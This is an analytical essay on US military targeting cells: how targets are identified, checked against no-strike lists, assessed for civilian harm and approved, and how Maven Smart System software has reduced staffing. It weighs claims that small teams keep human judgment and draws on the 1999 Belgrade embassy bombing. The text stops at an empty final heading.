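# Smaller Military Targeting Cells and What Is Left for Human Targeteers

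## What a targeting cell does

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that in 2022 a team of 20 in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used software called Maven Smart System to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US Army leaders now want units to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, where a decision means choosing or dismissing a proposed target, not necessarily firing at it.

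A targeting cell is the group in a military headquarters that finds, checks, prioritizes and passes on targets for attack. Its core members are targeteers, who are trained to identify targets, determine their position, choose weapons and estimate harm to civilians. Intelligence analysts supply information about the enemy, military lawyers advise, and a commander, or someone to whom the commander has delegated that authority, approves or refuses the strike.

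These people follow steps that are older than the software. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Commander's Handbook for Joint Time-Sensitive Targeting* (2002) divides the work into six phases, from the commander's objectives to the assessment of damage, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* uses the same six.

### The cell and the people around it

In an air campaign, the cell is part of an air operations center, the headquarters that plans and directs the campaign. The center has divisions for strategy, plans, current operations and intelligence. Most targeteers belong to the intelligence division, which lends them to the others. They work alongside the people who schedule aircraft and tankers, manage airspace and pass orders to the flying units.

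Much of the work is done outside the theater. The U.S. Air Force acknowledges in its doctrine that targeting staff in the theater are typically too few for thorough planning, so they draw on analysts at home, an arrangement called reachback. According to Major General Margaret Woodward, who commanded U.S. Air Forces Africa during the 2011 air operation over Libya, the Air Force Targeting Center developed about 75 percent of the targets and 90 percent of the weapon solutions. It also supplied roughly three-quarters of the collateral damage estimates and nearly all the damage assessments, so a head count of the cell in the theater would have missed most of this work.

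### Finding the truck and making sure of it

An enemy's air defenses might use a truck-mounted radar to help find aircraft and move it every few hours. U.S. Joint Forces Command gave mobile radar sites as one example of time-sensitive targets, which forces must strike soon after finding them because they may move or disappear.

The truck first appears as a radar signal or a shape on an image, which gives analysts only a lead. By then intelligence staff have already written a collection plan, which directs aircraft and satellites to the places where such radars probably operate, in the commander's order of priority. A good plan reduces the chance of missing the truck and of wasting scarce sensors on what the Air Force calls "unfocused detection".

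Next, an analyst has to establish that the object is a radar truck and that it belongs to the enemy. Under Air Force doctrine, this means determining whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type of equipment it is and, where possible, what its crew intends. This step, called positive identification, is meant to catch cases where the truck is actually a friendly vehicle or a civilian water tanker. In doubtful cases, the Pentagon's legal manual, as quoted by Lawfare, requires commanders to presume that a person is a civilian if no information indicates otherwise. The 2016 version said that no such legal presumption existed and was widely criticized for it.

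Much of the later work depends on this identification. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the analysts who later estimate civilian harm are not primarily responsible for it. If the "radar" is actually a water tanker, their estimate may predict the blast correctly but leave out the driver, because everyone has mistaken the driver for a soldier.

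The target's position comes from much the same sensors, and the 2002 handbook puts locating the target ahead of identifying it. Imagery specialists and targeteers produce coordinates and an elevation precise enough for a weapon. Their work guards against a bomb hitting the wrong building because it was given the wrong coordinates. People can also make mistakes when copying coordinates, so the flying unit has to check them again whenever the data cannot pass electronically between systems. Meanwhile, somebody must keep a sensor on the truck. If they lose it, they have to fix its position again and may have to restart the search.

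### Working out what else the strike would hit

The no-strike list records protected places that forces may not attack, such as hospitals, schools, dams, refugee camps and religious sites. The combatant commander, the officer in charge of US forces in a region, approves that region's list, and a no-strike coordinator manages it. Defense Intelligence Agency analysts supply many of the entries. Staff must compare every target with the latest version before an attack. They also consult a separate list of restricted targets, which are lawful to attack but only within limits. An enemy radar might be on it because listening to its signals is more useful than destroying it.

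The check is reliable only if the planner's copy of the list is current. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe headquarters that kept target lists in spreadsheets and slides, with different versions at different commands. A planner with an old copy could keep preparing a strike on a place that a colleague had already moved to the no-strike list.

A truck is unlikely to have its own entry, so its location matters. In 2003, for example, US defense officials accused Iraq of putting armored troop carriers in schoolyards. A school that the enemy uses for military purposes can lose its protection. Normally only the combatant commander or a delegate may change the school's status, but forces may act without that change when intelligence confirms the military use and time is short. If the truck is only parked next to the school, it remains a lawful target, and the cell includes the school in the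 next calculation.

That calculation is the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm a strike would do to civilians and civilian property. The 2015 instruction divides it into five levels. The analyst looks up the weapon's radius in a table and marks the area within that distance of the target. The radius combines the weapon's likely error with the reach of its main effects. If nothing protected lies inside the area, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. If something does, the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level, which has a more refined calculation and more restrictions on how to deliver the weapon.

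For the first three levels, the threshold is a less than 10 percent chance of serious wounds to a person standing in the open. Level 4 covers buildings and requires less than 1 percent structural damage from the blast. The analyst estimates the number of casualties only at level 5, using tables of population density for different kinds of places.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge gaps in the estimate. It assumes that the weapon works, and it leaves out secondary explosions, such as one in the truck's fuel tank. It also leaves out people whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty, such as pedestrians and those in passing cars, so for a truck beside a busy road it could omit most of the people at risk. The imagery used for it could be up to 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver.

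The five levels remain, but training for this work has become more formal. Master Sergeant Douglas Frickey, whose team handled time-sensitive targets in Iraq, told a military public affairs writer that on-the-job training was the only schooling available (Stutz, 2003, *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting*). Analysts now take a five-day course and must score 80 percent on both a practical and a written exam, according to the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026).

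Choosing the weapon, which the military calls weaponeering, cannot wait until the estimate is finished, because each depends on the other. A targeteer works out which weapon to use, how many, with what fuze and from what direction, then recommends a solution and gives the probability that it will work. The weapon must be strong enough to stop the radar transmitting without wrecking the school. A delayed fuze can shrink the danger area by letting the warhead bury itself before it explodes, so that the ground absorbs the fragments, and shifting the aimpoint can put the school outside the radius. Such measures have drawbacks, since a restricted approach may expose the aircrew to more fire or leave the truck undamaged.

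The legal adviser, called a judge advocate in the US forces, reviews the result as a whole and gives an opinion on whether the attack complies with the law of war and with the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when and how forces may fight. The central legal test is proportionality, which requires that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A radius table is not enough to apply this test, because even civilian harm estimated as "low" can be excessive if the target has no military value. The commander, not the legal adviser, must weigh the harm against the advantage.

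Some commands have also had specialist advisers on civilian harm. ProPublica, citing former personnel, reported in March 2026 that most commands now had at most one. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, had cut its team from ten to one before refilling "a handful" of the posts for the campaign against Iran.

### Who may approve the strike

The joint force commander, who leads all the services in an operation, approves a prioritized list of targets for the daily plan, and authority to attack them then passes down to the crews. Our truck turned up too late for the list, so the joint force commander may delegate the decision to the air commander, who may delegate it to the director of the air operations center or its chief of current operations. U.S. Joint Forces Command advised delegating this authority as low as possible, to whichever post understood the situation best and could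 communicate directly with the shooters. The approver either orders the attack or refuses it. Approval is also the last point at which one person sees the identification, the estimate, the weapon and the legal advice together and can notice whether they conflict.

High expected civilian harm moves the decision up the chain of command. Under the 2015 instruction, the rules for an operation could set a casualty cutoff. If the level 5 estimate exceeded it, the target became "sensitive" and went to a higher authority for review. The strike could still go ahead, but the strike commander could not accept that level of expected casualties alone. Certain sensitive targets needed approval from the defense secretary or the president. The practice was older than the instruction. Frickey told Stutz that in 2003 a report of high expected damage could go all the way to the defense secretary.

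Part of the reason is political. The Joint Chiefs warned that unlawful harm to civilians could bring global criticism and damage alliances and national goals, and an operations chief should not be the one to take those risks. Proportionality is probably also a reason, because a senior commander can better judge how much destroying one radar would help the campaign. Another reason, Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily, is that a cutoff forces officers to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable.

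It also takes time. During the war against the Islamic State, the Pentagon moved authority for some of the riskier strikes from Central Command to the commander of the war, Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, according to Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016). Unnamed defense officials described a sliding scale in which the acceptable number of civilian casualties rose with the target's value and varied with its location. In 2018 the Pentagon dropped the numerical casualty cutoff from its doctrine, according to Defense Daily.

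### The strike and the damage assessment

Once the order goes out, Air Force doctrine calls for confirmation that the target is hostile, and for the pilot or other operator to receive and understand the instruction. A controller on the ground or in another aircraft may also have to clear the crew to attack. These last checks exist because the target area can change while the staff work. The truck may have left, or a bus may have stopped beside it. The damage estimate could not have included the bus, so the crew and anyone watching through a sensor have to notice it. The Joint Chiefs therefore give weapon operators, as well as analysts and commanders, a duty to identify the target and look for civilian objects nearby.

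After the strike, analysts study new images and signals to assess the damage to the truck and how well the weapon performed, and they recommend whether to strike again. Mistakes can endanger crews, who may fly into range of a radar wrongly reported destroyed or risk their lives bombing a wreck. A separate assessment covers harm to civilians, and staff can compare it with the estimate.

### Days ahead or within minutes

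The truck could go through these steps on either of two schedules. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that staff know about early enough to include in a plan, normally 72 to 96 hours ahead. In the standard 72-hour version described by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, staff spend 12 hours on objectives, 24 on developing and ranking targets, and 30 on matching them with weapons and aircraft, with some overlap. Writing the air tasking order, which assigns every sortie for a 24-hour period, takes another six hours. A center usually has about five of these orders in progress at once.

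Outside intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, can also vet planned targets, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online*. The file on a target must address collateral damage before it reaches them.

Targets that come up too late for the day's order fall under dynamic targeting. The most urgent are time-sensitive targets, for which staff may have only minutes. A moving target can still be part of the deliberate plan. If a truck returns to the same hilltop every night, for example, planners can schedule aircraft to be on call for it.

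Under the 2002 handbook, staff were in principle to complete every phase of the process, except in particular cases that the commander specified. They saved time by working in parallel, and by settling priorities and rules and arranging standby aircraft before any target appeared. U.S. Joint Forces Command still acknowledged that less time for coordination meant more risk to friendly troops and civilians. In the simplest case, a headquarters might announce that it was about to fire instead of waiting for confirmation that the area was clear.

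The slower schedule has its own failures. Beckett (2020), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Automatic Target Recognition to Accelerate Deliberate Targeting*, interviewed five officers about the campaign against the Islamic State. One recalled targets passing through at least seven bodies, and another described different offices repeating the same intelligence review, weapon choice and damage estimate. Approval could take days or weeks, so one strike cell created its own procedure, "Planned Dynamic", which completed some strikes in as little as three hours. The repeated vetting may have been redundant, as Beckett says, but five interviews about delay cannot show how often later checks caught something that earlier ones had missed.

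## Which tasks software has taken over and which people still do

Much of the work in a targeting cell used to be fetching and copying data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, said that analysts once spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. He gave those figures in an interview and they were not measured, but they show the problem he wanted software to fix. His project produced Maven Smart System (MSS), now the US military's main decision-support system for targeting. A decision-support system gathers data and offers detections, options or recommendations, which a person accepts or rejects.

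### What the user sees

An MSS user works from a map that merges many feeds, including drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS, a Washington think tank, that the number has risen since. Before MSS, an analyst might have had to consult several unconnected systems, or printouts from terminals in different places. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that people had been moving detections between "eight or nine systems". That count is approximate, and Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, gives his figure as "six, eight, ten".

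Suppose a drone films the radar truck. Image-recognition software puts a yellow box around it on the user's screen. When the user selects the box, MSS proposes and ranks aircraft or launchers that could hit the truck, and the user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user then picks one, orders the strike and watches the result without leaving the program. At one demonstration, Al-Monitor (2026) reported, an official described Maven "magically" turning an observed threat into a targeting workflow. Neither account of the demonstrations mentions a lawyer or a collateral damage estimate, so the accounts are a poor guide to how many people a real strike involves.

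MSS also handles the paperwork. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the version that the XVIII Airborne Corps developed in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. That version passed each case from the intelligence analysts to the people choosing targets, sent the request for approval through the chain of command, and forwarded the case to the firing unit. After the strike, it returned the case to analysts and stored their damage assessments. Users saw only what their role and security clearance allowed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that several headquarters led by three- and four-star officers now brief directly from MSS instead of making slides.

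Users can also ask the system questions in plain English through a language model. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the model as an interface to the other tools, not a source of targeting recommendations.

### How the steps divide

Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on Project Maven, gave a rough count of the changes in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. She said the people building MSS had a decision cycle in which humans took part at six points. With MSS, computers were replacing humans at three of those points, and the human was becoming a supervisor at one more. She did not list the six points, but she said people still made the final decision to strike. Her reporting dates from 2023 and 2024.

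Going through the steps one at a time gives a finer picture, with one large gap.

| Step | Who does it | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting priorities | People | Decide which kinds of target matter |
| Merging data feeds | Software | Authorize new feeds |
| Finding the object | Software proposes, a person confirms | Review the labels |
| Identifying it as hostile | Software proposes, a person confirms | Establish whose it is |
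| Fixing its exact position | Software proposes, a person confirms | Run the measurement and judge the stated error |
| Building the target list | Software proposes, a person confirms | Choose the criteria and settle the order |
| Checking the no-strike list | Software proposes, a person confirms | Choose the lists and search radius, judge the matches |
| Estimating collateral damage | Unclear | Unclear |
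| Choosing a unit to strike | Software proposes, a person confirms | Pick from the ranked options |
| Weaponeering | Mostly people | Choose the number of weapons, the fuze and the direction |
| Legal review | People | Advise the commander |
| Approving the strike | People | Approve or refuse |
| Sending the order | Software | Nothing, once someone has approved |
| Releasing the weapon | People | Make the last check and fire |
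| Assessing the damage | Software proposes, a person confirms | Examine the results |

This division of labor fits Army artillery better than an air operations center. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found various digital tools in the Air Force, some of them using AI, but none that appeared to manage the whole air tasking cycle. They propose a tool that would, and suggest matching aircraft to targets with software like the kind parcel companies use for scheduling. It could draft a plan in minutes for people to review.

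### Finding and identifying the target

Analysts could no longer search all the imagery by eye. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Software therefore makes the first pass, and CSIS reports that analysts remain responsible for validating the labels. Checking labels does not reveal what the software missed. An analyst can reject a yellow box wrongly drawn around a water tanker, but an overlooked radar truck has no box to review and may go unnoticed unless someone happens to be watching that feed.

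Software may also influence where the sensors look. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, lists the "cueing" and "tasking" of military assets among the jobs that AI tools now help with or perform.

CSIS describes validating labels as quick and straightforward, which is plausible when the analyst only has to say what the object is. But an analyst often cannot tell from a picture of a truck whose it is. MSS helps by putting intercepted signals and other reports next to the image, but in CSIS's account the analyst still has to make sense of them.

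Many targets come from records rather than video. According to Defense One, Maven also cross-references military databases with public information to identify potential targets before and during a conflict. A headquarters building might enter the list because someone recorded it years ago. Checking that entry means finding out whether the record is still true, not just confirming a label on a video. Commanders can also generate lists by type of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and have the system rank them by strategic importance, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Somebody still has to decide whether the ranking suits the campaign.

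### Exact position

Software has long helped with target coordinates, but analysts did the measuring. An older briefing published by NDIA, a defense industry association, describes software that a manager used to assign each target to an analyst. The analyst measured the target's position and the manager approved the points before they went into the targeting database, so two people handled every set of coordinates.

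The arithmetic has since become more automatic. GXP (2026), which sells imagery software, advertises a tool that calculates the coordinates and estimates their error while an analyst runs the process. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which supplies the military with intelligence from imagery, wants to automate more of the work. Its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists "automate geolocation accuracy of detections" as one of its objectives.

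In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Manson recalls that Cukor had a simpler idea from the start, in which a user could click a white dot on a map to take a coordinate and target it. None of these sources establishes whether a coordinate taken from a detection in MSS can now reach a weapon without an analyst measuring it first. This matters most for weapons that fly to a coordinate, because they will hit that point whatever is there.

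### No-strike checks and civilian harm

The best public description of the no-strike check comes from Palantir, the company whose software underlies MSS. Its engineers demonstrated a "collateral concern check" at an exhibition in Washington, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. The operator sets a radius around the target, and the software searches the global no-strike list and any other data the commander has chosen for anything within that area. The commander can require several such checks before a strike.

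A related Palantir program, which the Air Force uses, can scan photographs, aid workers' reports, social media posts and other less orderly material for signs of civilians. The user confirms or rejects each sign, and the confirmed ones can go into the next check. This could catch people whom no list would include, such as families sheltering in an empty warehouse. The same search would be extremely difficult to do by hand at the speed of current operations.

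Software now looks up protected sites near a target, but people still have to choose the search radius and the lists to check. The software will miss a school next to a targeted truck if the radius is too small or the school isn't on any of those lists. According to the magazine, the no-strike list can be out of date, which is one reason Palantir wants to add fresher sources. A shared system does at least let every connected planner see when someone adds a site to the list.

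A demonstration doesn't show how often commands run these checks in war. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, likes the tools but told the magazine that he would not use them to stop a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. He expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day in such a war and argues that the most valuable ones, such as the commander of China's rocket forces, would be in deep bunkers far from civilians. He may be right about the bunkers, but his argument is less convincing for ports, bridges and railways.

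The large gap in the table is the collateral damage estimate. RUSI lists it among the tasks that AI tools in MSS "augment or perform", which could mean that the software assists an analyst or does the whole task. Looking up a weapon's radius and drawing the circle would be easy to automate, but forecasting casualties from population tables takes more judgment, for instance about whether a building is in use at night. RUSI does not say which parts the software does or whether a qualified analyst reviews every result, and it adds that the degree of human oversight in the war with Iran remains unclear. The Pentagon could clarify this by publishing who signs an estimate and what that person has to check, without revealing anything about a particular target.

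### Weapons and legal advice

The sources seem to disagree about whether software or people match weapons to targets. Defense One calls this matching one of Maven's three core functions, but a human "weaponeer" does it in the planning process the same article describes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI tools are unlikely to do weaponeering reliably, because it still requires experienced people.

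The two accounts conflict much less if they refer to different choices. The public demonstrations show software ranking the aircraft and launchers that could reach a target. Weaponeering also covers finer choices, such as the fuze, that could keep the blast away from the school. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco were also writing about air campaigns, which require more complicated planning than artillery. Still, software may be taking on more of this work. According to a RUSI publication, AI tools almost certainly played some part in the "tracking, modelling and/or weaponeering" for at least one target in Iran. In June 2025 an Air Force squadron in Nevada tested a tool meant to give real-time recommendations to the teams that handle dynamic targets.

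Legal review appears to have changed least. In Defense One's outline, a lawyer still tells the commander what the consequences of various strikes would be. CSIS reproduces a Palantir list of six MSS capabilities. One helps staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies, but none is a legal review of strikes. The list is not exhaustive, so its omission of legal review is weak evidence. RUSI treats automated proportionality assessments only as a possibility, and says that senior officers would then need to understand how accurate the assessments were. Even if the lawyer's formal role is unchanged, software increasingly produces the material the lawyer reviews.

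### Approval, firing and damage assessment

People still approve strikes, but MSS shortens the steps before and after approval. Once a person has approved an artillery strike, MSS sends the target data and the fire order to the computer system that controls the guns and rocket launchers. Nobody has to retype the coordinates, which removes a known source of error but also removes a person who might have read the order and questioned it.

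*Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports an even shorter chain, which Palantir's representatives described to Rozouvan. In their example, the platform sent a message to an aircraft's fire control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on from a phone or tablet. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defense work in the UK, said the system could adapt to how far a military wanted to automate targeting, within the law. If so, how people and software divide the last few steps depends largely on what each customer asks for, and it is hard to infer one army's arrangements from another's.

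After the strike, MSS can store and review damage reports, according to the Arms Control Association. In Probasco's account, the case still goes back to analysts who examine the damage. The software can collect evidence that the truck burned, but a person has to judge whether the radar could still transmit.

### From assembling a case to judging one

A targeteer used to build the case for a strike by requesting imagery, finding the signals report, comparing lists and pasting the results into slides. MSS now builds the target folder, the file that holds what the military knows about a target, and shares it with everyone who has access. The targeteer can open a folder that already contains an image, a label and a position, but still has to decide whether its contents are consistent.

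This saves a great deal of labor, but someone who opens a finished folder sees mainly what the search found, while a person who has assembled the case also knows which questions went unanswered. If nobody asked the local water company whether it had trucks in the area, the folder will probably not show that the question was never asked.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see a similar risk. Generations of officers learned, sometimes painfully, to double-check what they were given, but they may now assume that the system "already cross-checks everything". In principle, the software makes checking easier because the sources are in one place. People also told Manson that the system tags every piece of data, so a reviewer could trace it afterwards. This is useful for an investigation, but it helps before a strike only if the targeteer has time to trace the data and a reason to do so.

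The job now also includes monitoring the software. MSS lets users choose which algorithms to apply, and soldiers in the XVIII Airborne Corps told Probasco's team that they had noticed one algorithm becoming less reliable as the weather changed and had worked with the developers to improve it. An earlier trial in Somalia went worse at first. Manson told Hendrix that the labels flickered on and off and marked everything in view, so the drone analysts soon stopped using them. Project Maven then sent someone who knew the analysts' work, and they began adjusting details such as whether to mark a person with a box or a solid blob, since a blob might keep a reviewer from seeing a weapon on the person's shoulder.

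It is also less clear who reviews the detections. Cukor wanted to bypass the intelligence staff, where most targeteers work, and deliver AI straight to operations. Manson describes MSS as a platform that is full of intelligence and used by operators. An operations officer may therefore be looking at detections that an intelligence analyst would once have worked on first.

### Training and new posts

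The services have created some new roles around the software. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an artilleryman, became the XVIII Airborne Corps' "AI fires officer", responsible for developing MSS for artillery and bringing it into use. His corps learned to use the system largely through exercises. Developers produced a new version about every 90 days, and soldiers tested it on the whole sequence from finding a target to firing at it, first in simulations and later with live rounds at practice targets. The corps could then change its procedures and the software together. The soldiers probably learned more about the system's faults this way than they would have from a manual, but a unit that receives the finished product doesn't get the same experience.

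The Marine Corps has had to train people on a larger scale. In August 2025 it gave dozens of units training and access to Maven, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026), and it has since put training materials on a secure website. In October 2026 it told commands to name a Maven Smart System implementation lead, who must identify counterparts at the levels above and below, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). Two specialist teams, Task Force Maven and Project Dynamis, support the rollout.

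These posts are mainly about getting the software into use. Judging its nominations is a separate skill, and a certificate for it would have to test whether a targeteer can spot a bad nomination. Collateral damage analysts already have to pass an exam, which is a precedent for such a certificate. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest training and certification as a partial remedy for automation bias, the habit of following a machine's advice when it is wrong. They also want evaluation teams at the combatant commands.

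### The spread of MSS

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the NGA's director, told Breaking Defense (2025) that by May 2025 Maven was available to every service and combatant command. By early 2026 every combatant command had licenses for the Maven Smart System (MSS), and in April Manson said all of them were using it. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg had ordered the Pentagon to make MSS a program of record, which gives it a formal place in the budget. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the number of users roughly doubled between January and September, to more than 100,000, and that the Pentagon was extending the system to the National Guard Bureau.

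The Marine Corps followed with a license for the whole service, including the reserves, from October 1, 2026. Its earlier license covered only certain commands, and only on the military's secret network. Now authorized Marines at any level can have accounts on each network they are allowed to use. Having an account doesn't mean that a Marine helps choose targets. Many will use theirs for other work, such as filing situation reports, where a Maven application has already replaced the manual process.

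## The view that a small team can keep the judgment

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, gave a short version of this view in a video on March 11, 2026, during the war with Iran. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," he said, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. He added that AI tools could turn work that had taken hours or even days "into seconds". In April he told reporters that humans were "always in the loop", according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026).

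Cooper's assurance is about who decides. A commander who makes every final decision could still make many of them badly, so people who hold this view also have to explain why a small staff would prepare those decisions as well as a large one did. Their explanation starts with how the large staff spent its time.

### The argument from clerical work

Supporters rarely set out the whole argument, but their statements fit together like this:

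1. Most people in the old targeting staffs spent most of their time finding, copying and re-entering data.
2. That work introduced errors and called for little judgment.
3. Software can do it faster and more accurately.
4. The people who remain can spend the time saved on the cases that need thought.
5. A much smaller cell can therefore decide as well as the old one, or better.

In a March 2026 interview, Cukor estimated that staff had spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it, according to CSIS. This is the best-known evidence on the question. Cukor was defending a program he had founded, so he had some reason to exaggerate how bad things were before it. But staff officers describe much the same problem. At nearly every command that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco visited or contacted, somebody joked that Microsoft Office was the primary weapon system behind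 the targeting process.

Moving data by hand probably also caused errors, since people mistype coordinates and plan from old lists. Delays in handling data can be dangerous too. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators that on the first day of the war with Iran his staff realized that Reaper drones and other aircraft were at risk. A small team used AI to move top-secret intelligence that would help the aircraft avoid Iranian threats, with humans "on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time", according to C4ISRNET's *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*. Conley's example concerns warning aircraft, not choosing targets, but it is a clear case of people being safer because software took over the movement of data.

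Supporters want people to spend their time on decisions like one that Houston Cantwell, a retired Air Force brigadier general, described to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In 2010 he was escorting an Army convoy in Afghanistan when it came under fire from four directions in a town. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings, but he and his wingman held back because the bombs would also have destroyed nearby buildings and the enemy fire didn't seem to be hitting anyone. A gunship dealt with the attackers 15 minutes later. With better data, Cantwell might have known sooner that the gunship was coming, but he would still have had to weigh the harm to the town against the risk to the convoy.

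CSIS goes furthest in claiming that nothing is lost. It argues that because people can check the AI's labels, MSS can "speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Being able to check the labels lets people keep exercising judgment, but it doesn't show that their judgment is as good as before, which depends on how carefully they check. The figures CSIS gives to support its claim measure speed and staffing, not the quality of judgment.

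### Newer information about civilians

Some supporters argue that software could make strikes safer for civilians as well as faster, because tools like Palantir's can add newer information, such as cell phone locations, to an outdated no-strike list. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI might help militaries improve their record on civilian casualties. She suggested it could also model damage to water or power systems more accurately, or account for local building materials.

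This is probably the most attractive part of the view, but it depends on someone having recorded that the civilians were there. Phone data would reveal little about families in a town where the network had failed.

Deptula also hopes that targets will be approved faster. In 2015, he said, planners told him that approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days, because for some targets commanders had to be certain that no civilians would be harmed. Better information might give commanders that assurance sooner. But Deptula also said that policy, not a lack of intelligence or technology, limited decisions early in the war in Afghanistan. When a four-star general has to approve every bomb, a faster search saves time only if someone relaxes that rule as a result.

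Spink sees a tension between the speed AI offers and the need to check carefully who lives near a target. An unnamed Pentagon official told the magazine that using speed as an advantage brings "a much higher risk for civilians". Both concerns are about how a command uses the software, because the same search could support a slower, more careful review or a faster strike.

### Large staffs made grave mistakes too

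Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that mistakes happened "despite large staffs and rigorous processes". Their examples include NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares small cells with an ideal large staff that never existed. But two cases can't show whether small or large staffs make fewer mistakes, and the details of the Belgrade bombing support the argument less than a brief mention of it suggests.

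In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, George Tenet (1999), then head of the CIA, explained the error to a congressional committee. The agency wanted to nominate the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply directorate as a target. The agency had a street address but no coordinates, and none of its three maps showed the building. An officer estimated the position with a land navigation method that gives only an approximate location, and mistakenly chose the Chinese embassy, about 300 meters from the headquarters.

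The CIA reviewed the nomination in three meetings, and nobody asked how the officer had located the building. Reviewers at US European Command and the Joint Staff then assumed the location was accurate. They compared the coordinates with a database entry that an analyst had made for the same target, a check Tenet called circular. A search for protected sites nearby found nothing, because every database still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996, about four miles away.

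One intelligence officer did have doubts. He had learned by chance of the nomination, which had nothing to do with his usual work, and he remembered reading that the headquarters was a block away. He phoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike and again on the day of the strike, when the aircraft was already on its way. He never suspected that the building was an embassy, and the officers in Naples thought he was saying that it was still a legitimate target.

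A shared, current database would have prevented this, as supporters of the software would expect. But a small cell searching the same outdated databases would have reached the same reassuring result faster. The person who came closest to stopping the strike had no assigned part in it, and a smaller organization is less likely to include someone like him.

The case also weakens the claim that clerical work adds nothing. US officials who had served in Belgrade knew that the embassy had moved, but nobody entered the new address. Tenet told the committee that database upkeep was widely seen as unrewarding and was often the first activity cut when resources were tight. *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000) reports that he had raised the problem in a secret document two months before the bombing. A cell can probably do without the person who copies coordinates from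 one system to another, but someone still has to find out that an embassy has moved and record it.

### Ammunition and air tasking

If so much staff work is clerical, it should be possible to save labor outside targeting too. In July 2026 Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco proposed two other areas. One is ammunition supply, which becomes more urgent when faster targeting makes artillery units run out sooner. Planners forecast what the guns will fire, ask units what they have left, write an order and arrange delivery. They do much of this coordination by voice, email and chat, and the units' stock reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. MSS already holds the targets that the forecast depends on. With live data on stocks, trucks and roads, it could keep a draft order up to date for a commander to review and send.

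The other proposal is to shorten the 72-hour air tasking cycle. The target list locks 36 hours before the aircraft fly. To add a target after that, planners have to take aircraft from another mission, which can disrupt plans for tankers, escorts and crews throughout the schedule. One of the two authors repeatedly saw General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, frustrated at having to wait three or four days to hit a couple of dozen known targets that had suddenly become priorities. Software could work out the changes needed across the schedule and generate options. The authors think allocating and scheduling aircraft might take a few hours, including review, instead of 12 to 18.

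People who hold this view expect more trouble from the data than from the software. Suppose a target requires a missile that only some pilots are qualified to use. If only the squadron has the record of who is qualified, somebody has to call and ask. The call is clerical work, but it will be necessary until the squadron shares its records.

Both proposals seem plausible because planners can check the results, such as whether a tanker has enough fuel for the aircraft assigned to it. Whether a truck belongs to the enemy is harder to check, so success with schedules would be weak evidence that a small cell can identify targets well.

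The authors concede serious risks. They cite research linking heavy reliance on AI tools to lower critical thinking scores, and they warn that image classifiers can be wrong while reporting high confidence. A military that has cut its staff may also cope badly when the system fails. They expect pressure for further cuts, because leaders who see how quickly the software moves information may underestimate the people and time that difficult judgments require. They conclude that the effect on civilians will depend largely on how well militaries implement the software and how well humans oversee it.

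### Where the saved time goes

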